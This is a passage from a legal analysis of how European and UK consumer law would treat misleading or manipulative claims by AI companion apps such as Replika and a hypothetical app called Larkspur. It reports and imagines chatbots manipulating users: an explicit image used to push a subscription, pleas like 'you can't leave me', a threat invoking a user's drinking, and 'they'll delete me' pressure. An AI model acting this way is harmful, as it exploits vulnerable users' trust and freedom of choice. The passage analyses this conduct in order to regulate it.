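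Article 5 of the GDPR sets a broader principle that comes closer to deception. It requires companies to process data fairly, as well as lawfully and transparently. An authority could argue that it's unfair to obtain someone's secrets by falsely promising not to judge them. The Garante didn't make that argument. It mentioned fairness when it criticised the privacy policy, but its formal finding under Article 5(1)(a) covers only lawfulness and transparency.

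### Replika as a consumer law case

No consumer authority appears to have ruled on Luka's descriptions of Replika. In Italy, the AGCM, the competition and consumer authority, would handle such a case. It would first have to establish exactly what Italian users saw in early 2023, and in which language, because the Garante paraphrased most of Luka's claims.

The most useful sentence for a case about character is the app stores' description of Replika, quoted by PwC, as being for "anyone who wants a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". It implies that Replika is meant to be such a friend, because there would otherwise be no point in addressing people who want one. Luka could argue that the sentence describes the customer and not the app, but this implication makes that defence weak.

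| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence the authority would need |
|---|---|---|
| A friend with "no judgment" or "drama" | Character | A representative sample of conversations from early 2023, including some in which users confided something shameful |
| Improves mood and calms anxiety | Result | The studies Luka held at the time, preferably ones that compared users with similar people who didn't use Replika |
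| Rated 17+ | Audience | Records of the sign-up process, and evidence of what parents took the rating to mean |

The Garante's evidence would have little bearing on the claim about judgement, because sexual messages sent to someone who wanted a friend are a serious failure but not judgements. They fit "drama" somewhat better, and they clearly contradict "friend" for people who chose that setting. For other customers, sex was part of the attraction, and Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* lists sexting among the features of the paid subscription. The authority would therefore have to separate conversations by the kind of companion the user had chosen. The Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues collected include alleged verbal abuse from the right period, but they can't show how common it was.

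Luka may have held better evidence. It told the Garante that users could mark replies with reactions such as "love", "funny", "meaningless" and "offensive", and that it collected these reactions with excerpts from the conversations. A consumer authority could ask for the replies marked "offensive" and count how many shamed the user. The count would be imperfect, because some users would mark a bad joke as offensive and others would be hurt but close the app without marking anything. But if many of those replies were cruel, Luka would struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt its description.

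Luka also told the Garante that it had built filters to recognise language associated with self-harm, insults and murder. The filters would help Luka's defence if it had advertised only that it tried to make Replika kind. They would help much less in defending the claim of "no judgment", and the authority could ask how often they had failed.

The claims about mood and anxiety would depend on Luka's own research. The Garante never tested them. It worried that Replika could affect fragile people, but that could be true even if the app made most users feel better. It cited foreign news reports of self-harm associated with the app but gave no details that would show whether Replika was the cause.

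The 17+ rating would be the easiest part of the case to investigate, because testers could open accounts and record what happened. Proving that the rating was a misleading claim would be harder. A film's age rating describes its content and doesn't guarantee that a child can't watch it at home, and consumers might read an app's rating the same way. The authority would have a stronger case if Luka had told parents that it kept minors out. Luka's letters to the Garante wouldn't count as such a claim, because consumers didn't see them.

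The AGCM could forbid the misleading words and order Luka to publish a correction. The Garante also has some power over publicity. In the OpenAI case it ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, and the court annulled both that order and the fine. But the Garante's authority comes from data protection law, which gives it no general power to decide whether an advertisement describes a product accurately, so Luka could obey the entire April 2025 order and still advertise a friend with "no judgment".

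## European unfair commercial practices law

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), covers misleading and aggressive selling, online and offline. Member states write the directive into their own law, so a court in Rome applies the Italian Consumer Code and a court in Berlin applies a German statute, but the main rules are the same. The AGCM would apply the Italian version if it took up the case against Luka that the Garante never brought.

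Suppose Larkspur's makers translate their listing and start selling the app across the EU for ten euros a month.

### The general clause

Article 5 of the directive bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a business in that field) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Material distortion means impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision enough to change that decision. A company that sold a companion app to people in distress without ever testing how it replied to them would probably fall short of professional diligence, even if its listing contained no false statement.

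The AGCM would rarely need this general rule, because a misleading or aggressive practice is unfair without separate proof that the company was careless. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for misleading practices in 2013, in a case about an Austrian travel agency whose brochure offered certain hotels exclusively. The hotels had guaranteed exclusivity in their contracts but, without the agency's knowledge, had also promised rooms to a competitor. The court held that such a false statement could be misleading even if the agency had taken every reasonable care. By the same reasoning, Larkspur's makers couldn't defend the claim "never judges" by showing how carefully they had trained the app.

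Article 5 also protects "the common and legitimate advertising practice of making exaggerated statements", along with statements not meant to be taken literally. This is the European counterpart of puffery, and "a wonderful friend" would be safe under it. "Never judges" is harder to classify. The company could answer that people say such things loosely about their friends. But the sentence on exaggeration comes at the end of the paragraph on vulnerable consumers, so a court would have to decide whether a company that advertises to people who feel ashamed can expect them to discount a promise not to judge them.

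### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

The directive's benchmark is a consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Under its recitals, the explanations printed before the rules, a judge decides how such a person would typically react. The test isn't statistical, so the judge doesn't need a survey. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC can win by showing that an advertisement misled a significant minority. If a survey found that Larkspur's listing had misled 20% of readers, a European judge could accept the figure and still conclude that the typical reader understood it correctly.

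The average consumer benchmark demands less of consumers than its wording suggests. In a 2024 case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers insurance alongside their loans, the Court of Justice held that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's judgement. A company therefore can't assume that its readers weigh every word rationally.

If a company aims its advertising at a group, the test is how the advertising affects the average member of that group, much as in American law. A separate rule protects vulnerable people from practices aimed at everybody. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the company could reasonably have foreseen this.

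The foreseeability rule matters most for general-purpose chatbots. An American plaintiff would have to argue that a description of ChatGPT was directed at vulnerable people or mainly affected them, whereas a European authority could rely on the fact that OpenAI should have foreseen its effect on them. The makers of companion apps can hardly dispute that they should foresee this effect, especially when an app asks new users about their mental health, as Replika does.

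It is less clear who belongs to the group. Dana's drinking might count as an infirmity, but loneliness isn't one, and lonely people aren't necessarily credulous. *Manipulation and the AI Act*, citing the legal scholar Claire Boine, points out that some adults are vulnerable even though they have no mental illness and fit none of the listed categories. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, takes a broader view in its 2021 guidance on the directive. It accepts that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, but courts don't have to follow the guidance.

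### Misleading statements

Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every fact in it is correct. The deception must concern one of the subjects the article lists and must be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer wouldn't otherwise have made.

The list of subjects fits claims about an AI's character well. It includes a product's main characteristics, such as its benefits, risks, fitness for purpose and the results to expect from using it. It also includes the results of tests, which would cover a claim such as "tested by psychologists".

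A transactional decision is a decision whether to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. The Court of Justice reads the term broadly. In 2013 it held that deciding to enter a shop counted, in a case about an Italian supermarket that had advertised a discounted laptop it didn't have in stock. Downloading a free app after reading its listing probably counts too. Whether confiding in the app counts is more doubtful. Dana's disclosure could matter by itself in an American case, but in Europe her lawyer would do better to argue that the slogan persuaded her to subscribe or to stay.

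A false statement to a single customer can count as a misleading commercial practice. A Hungarian cable company, UPC, gave a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, and he had to pay a small extra charge as a result. UPC argued that a single mistake by an employee wasn't a commercial practice. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2015, and held that it didn't matter that UPC hadn't intended to mislead him or that he could have checked the date himself. That ruling could apply to what Larkspur writes in conversation. If Dana asks whether her messages are private before she renews, and the app falsely replies "This stays between us", she is in much the same position as the cable customer. The company behind Larkspur would argue that a language model, unlike an employee, doesn't speak for it, and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on that.

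Article 6 also has a rule that seems to fit behaviour documents. A company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in the code, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable, not aspirational. OpenAI's promise about system messages is firm, and anyone with access to the company's records could verify it, while "we aim to maximize users' autonomy" is an aspiration. But the directive defines a code as rules for the behaviour of *traders*, which suggests industry codes, and most of the Model Spec instructs a model. An authority could avoid this problem by relying on "the extent of the trader's commitments", another subject listed in Article 6.

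### Misleading omissions

Article 7 covers omissions. A company must give the average consumer the material information she needs, in the context, to make an informed decision, and it must not hide that information or provide it unclearly or too late.

Article 7 reaches further than American deception law, which may not cover complete silence. The test is what the consumer needed to know. If Larkspur's developers found in testing that the app shames a tenth of the people who confess something, the company would have to consider telling buyers, even if it had deleted the slogan. The company could argue that no advertisement has room for every fault, and the directive does allow for limited space, but this argument is weak for an app store listing, which has plenty of room.

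### Who has to produce the evidence

Article 12 requires member states to empower their courts or authorities to demand evidence for a company's factual claims, where that seems appropriate in the circumstances. If the company provides too little evidence or none, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

This could help Dana considerably, because in California she would have to prove the slogan false herself, while in Milan she could ask the court to make Larkspur's makers produce their test results. But Article 12, unlike the FTC's rule, sets no deadline for having the evidence, so the company might still be able to defend the slogan with tests run after Dana complained, if the results supported it and applied to the version she had used.

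### Aggressive practices

A company can break the directive without saying anything false. Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, and is likely to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice and so change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. Courts consider how persistent the practice was, whether the language was threatening or abusive, and whether the company exploited a consumer's misfortune it knew about.

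According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, two experiences Boine recorded with Replika may qualify as unfair commercial practices. The chatbot sent her a blurred, sexually explicit image and encouraged her to subscribe to see it. When she said she would delete the app, it wrote, "No you can't leave me. I won't allow you to leave me". The image is the easier case because it led directly to a request for payment. The plea to stay would matter most if she had been cancelling a subscription, because cancelling is plainly a transactional decision. An average user could still have dismissed the message and deleted the app, but someone who had talked to the chatbot every night for a year might not have.

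Suppose Dana tries to cancel, and Larkspur replies, "You'll be drinking again within a week if I'm gone." That reply uses a misfortune to influence her decision. The app's memory contained information about her drinking, and the company built that memory so that the app could use what people had told it. The company's lawyers would still argue that nobody there knew about her drinking. No court appears to have decided whether information in an app's memory counts as the company's knowledge.

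American law has no close equivalent. An FTC case about the same message would have to meet the stricter test for unfairness, while the European rule requires only that the pressure was likely to change the consumer's decision.

### The blacklist

Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove that they affected anyone's decision. One is falsely claiming that a product can cure illnesses, dysfunctions or malformations. "Larkspur cures depression" would be illegal if it were false. "Cures loneliness" wouldn't be covered by the ban, because loneliness isn't an illness. "Eases anxiety" wouldn't be covered either if a court took it to describe everyday worry. Both claims could still be misleading under Article 6.

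Another item covers false claims that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product, which would apply if the company invented a psychologists' endorsement. The list also bans telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. A companion's message saying "they'll delete me if you don't subscribe" would closely resemble this, but a chatbot has no job or livelihood. Because the bans are automatic, courts have good reason not to read them broadly, and the AGCM would have a stronger case if it treated the message as an aggressive practice.

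The table compares how the two systems would probably treat some statements Larkspur might make. No court has decided these cases, so the entries are inferences from the rules.

| What the company or app communicates | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "Supportive", standing alone | Probably puffery | Probably permitted exaggeration |
| "Never judges you" | The FTC can demand evidence dating from before the claim; a private plaintiff may have to prove it false | A court or authority can demand evidence; later tests may count |
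| Nothing about harsh replies to people who confess | Difficult to treat as deception unless it makes another statement a half-truth | Misleading if buyers need the information |
| "Cures depression" | Unlawful without strong evidence, usually controlled trials | On the blacklist if false |
| "You can't leave me", to someone who is cancelling | Unfair only if it causes substantial injury | Aggressive if it is likely to change her decision |

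### The AGCM's cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

The AGCM has applied these rules to chatbots in three cases, all about false outputs. It opened the best-known case in 2025, alleging that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, which could violate the Consumer Code's articles on unfair and misleading practices (ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*). DeepSeek had displayed only a generic notice, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a lawyers' summary of the decision.

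DeepSeek is free to use, but the AGCM reasoned that choosing to use a chatbot is a commercial decision even if no money changes hands, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports. That reasoning would also cover a free version of Larkspur. The AGCM applied consumer law instead of the EU's specific laws on AI or online platforms, which led to a dispute with Italy's communications regulator over which of them was responsible.

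The AGCM closed the case in December 2025 and published the decision the next month. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the company gave binding commitments in return. The Italian Competition Authority (2026), as the AGCM calls itself in English, later described them together with those of Mistral, a French company, and Nova AI, a service run from Turkey:

- All three put permanent warnings about hallucinations, in Italian, below the chat window.
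- They also agreed to tell people before they register or buy that the answers may be unreliable and need checking.
- DeepSeek promised to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, while the AGCM recognised that nobody can yet prevent them entirely.
- Nova AI agreed to explain that it merely gives access to several other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers.

The AGCM found no infringement in any of the cases. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* calls the commitments a benchmark for adequate warnings, but they bind only the companies that gave them. The companies had 120 days to comply before risking fines.

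The cases are useful to someone in Dana's position mainly for their theory. If people need to know that a chatbot makes things up before they choose it, they presumably also need to know that a chatbot described as a "supportive friend" sometimes humiliates its users. The remedy is less encouraging, because the AGCM accepted warnings and there is little evidence that warnings change what chatbot users believe. Only Nova AI's commitment corrects a description of the product itself, and it concerns how the service works. The AGCM did not test a word such as "supportive" or "non-judgmental" in any of the three decisions.

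### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the directive's rules when it left the EU, and later re-enacted them with changes in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under that Act, a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, so a British authority wouldn't need to classify loneliness as an infirmity. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it without going to court.

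Complaints about advertisements usually go to the Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds. Its code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. This requirement is much closer to the FTC's substantiation rule than Article 12 is. The authority can't impose fines, but it can have an advertisement withdrawn and publish its ruling.

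### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act doesn't contain a rule against describing a chatbot inaccurately. Two of its provisions still bear on companion apps.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Rauh and colleagues ask whether the manipulative designs they found in companion apps fall under the first prohibition.

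*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the prohibition is unlikely to stop much. It discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, which helps a case like this. But an authority would have to show that the chatbot's manipulation caused the death of a man who was already in despair, and that the company could have foreseen it. It would be even harder to prove that a year of belittling replies had left someone lonelier. Under the UCPD, the AGCM would need to show only that the company's practice was likely to change a consumer's decision to buy or cancel.

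Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Larkspur's makers could comply with one sentence at the start of the first conversation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* compares the result to a magic show, where the audience knows that the trick isn't real but falls for it anyway. It cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when they saw a notice that it used AI. One study can't establish that such notices generally backfire, but telling people that a chatbot is an AI is unlikely to correct a false promise that it is kind.

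### Is existing law enough?

Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that existing EU law already deals with manipulative design, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Rauh and colleagues partly agree. They think authorities could already act against companion apps that make money through manipulation or impose unfair terms, but they want the EU to update its lists of unfair terms and practices to cover generative AI.

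*Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, a position paper from BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, calls current law insufficient. Boine discusses gaps in EU and American law in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design (with Claire Boine)* and emphasises how design and free-to-start pricing can foster dependency.

Other critics think the rules are sound but hard to use. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* observes that much of the harm happens in private conversations and affects some users more than others. It adds that a clinical study of these harms could make the chatbot legally a medical device, and that this risk discourages the research regulators need.

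Medical device law also has a gap, because it depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. Replika's maker has described the app as designed to improve people's mood and emotional wellbeing, while stating that it is not a medical device provider. Gennari and a co-author argue that the law should consider how a product functions as well as what its maker says it is for. Under the present rule, a company can avoid the strict requirements for medical devices by describing its app as a friend, and is then subject only to consumer law.

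Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different harms in mind. The directive seems adequate for false descriptions, because Article 6 covers them and Article 12 lets a court demand the company's tests, though it lacks decided cases. The critics' case is strongest when an app is exactly as warm as its listing promises and a user slowly comes to depend on it. Nobody has misled her, and there may be no moment at which anyone pressured her into a purchase.

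### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

The Commission has proposed two laws that would address dependency more directly. One of them, the KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would extend to general chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, but can't simulate how a year of use would affect a teenager.

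The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Some of the less noticeable changes would matter more for character claims. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. Dana could then argue that "I'd never judge you" kept her using the app, without having to connect the claim to a payment.

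The definition of vulnerability would also change. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would cover disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement or a relapse into drinking could easily qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, in which case the new wording would leave out some of the people companion apps appeal to most.

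Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the bans on manipulative design but objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. This is a serious weakness for companion apps if protection depends on a setting, because people attached to an app are unlikely to switch off the features that made them attached.

Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force. Until then, the UCPD still governs a listing like Larkspur's.

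### Fines and collective claims

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| UCPD, in coordinated cases across several countries | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown |
| Italian Consumer Code, in ordinary AGCM cases | €10 million |
| UK Act of 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher |
| AI Act, prohibited manipulation | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, generally whichever is higher |
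| AI Act, failure to disclose that a chatbot is an AI | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, generally whichever is higher |
| Digital Fairness Act, as proposed, in cases the Commission brings itself | 6% of worldwide turnover |

("At least" means that each country must allow fines of that size, and may allow larger ones.)

Since 2022, the European Union has also required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Few people would sue over a ten-euro subscription, but under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in to such a claim or are included unless they opt out, but people living in other countries must always opt in.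 The directive also covers breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that class actions are increasing across the EU, although the system is still becoming established.

For a small company, a collective claim could cost more than a fine. If Larkspur had 200,000 subscribers in the countries concerned, each paying €120 a year, its turnover there would be €24 million, and a 4% fine would be €960,000. If a court decided that an app that sometimes shames people is worth a quarter less than one that never does, and every subscriber joined the claim, refunds for one year would total €6 million.
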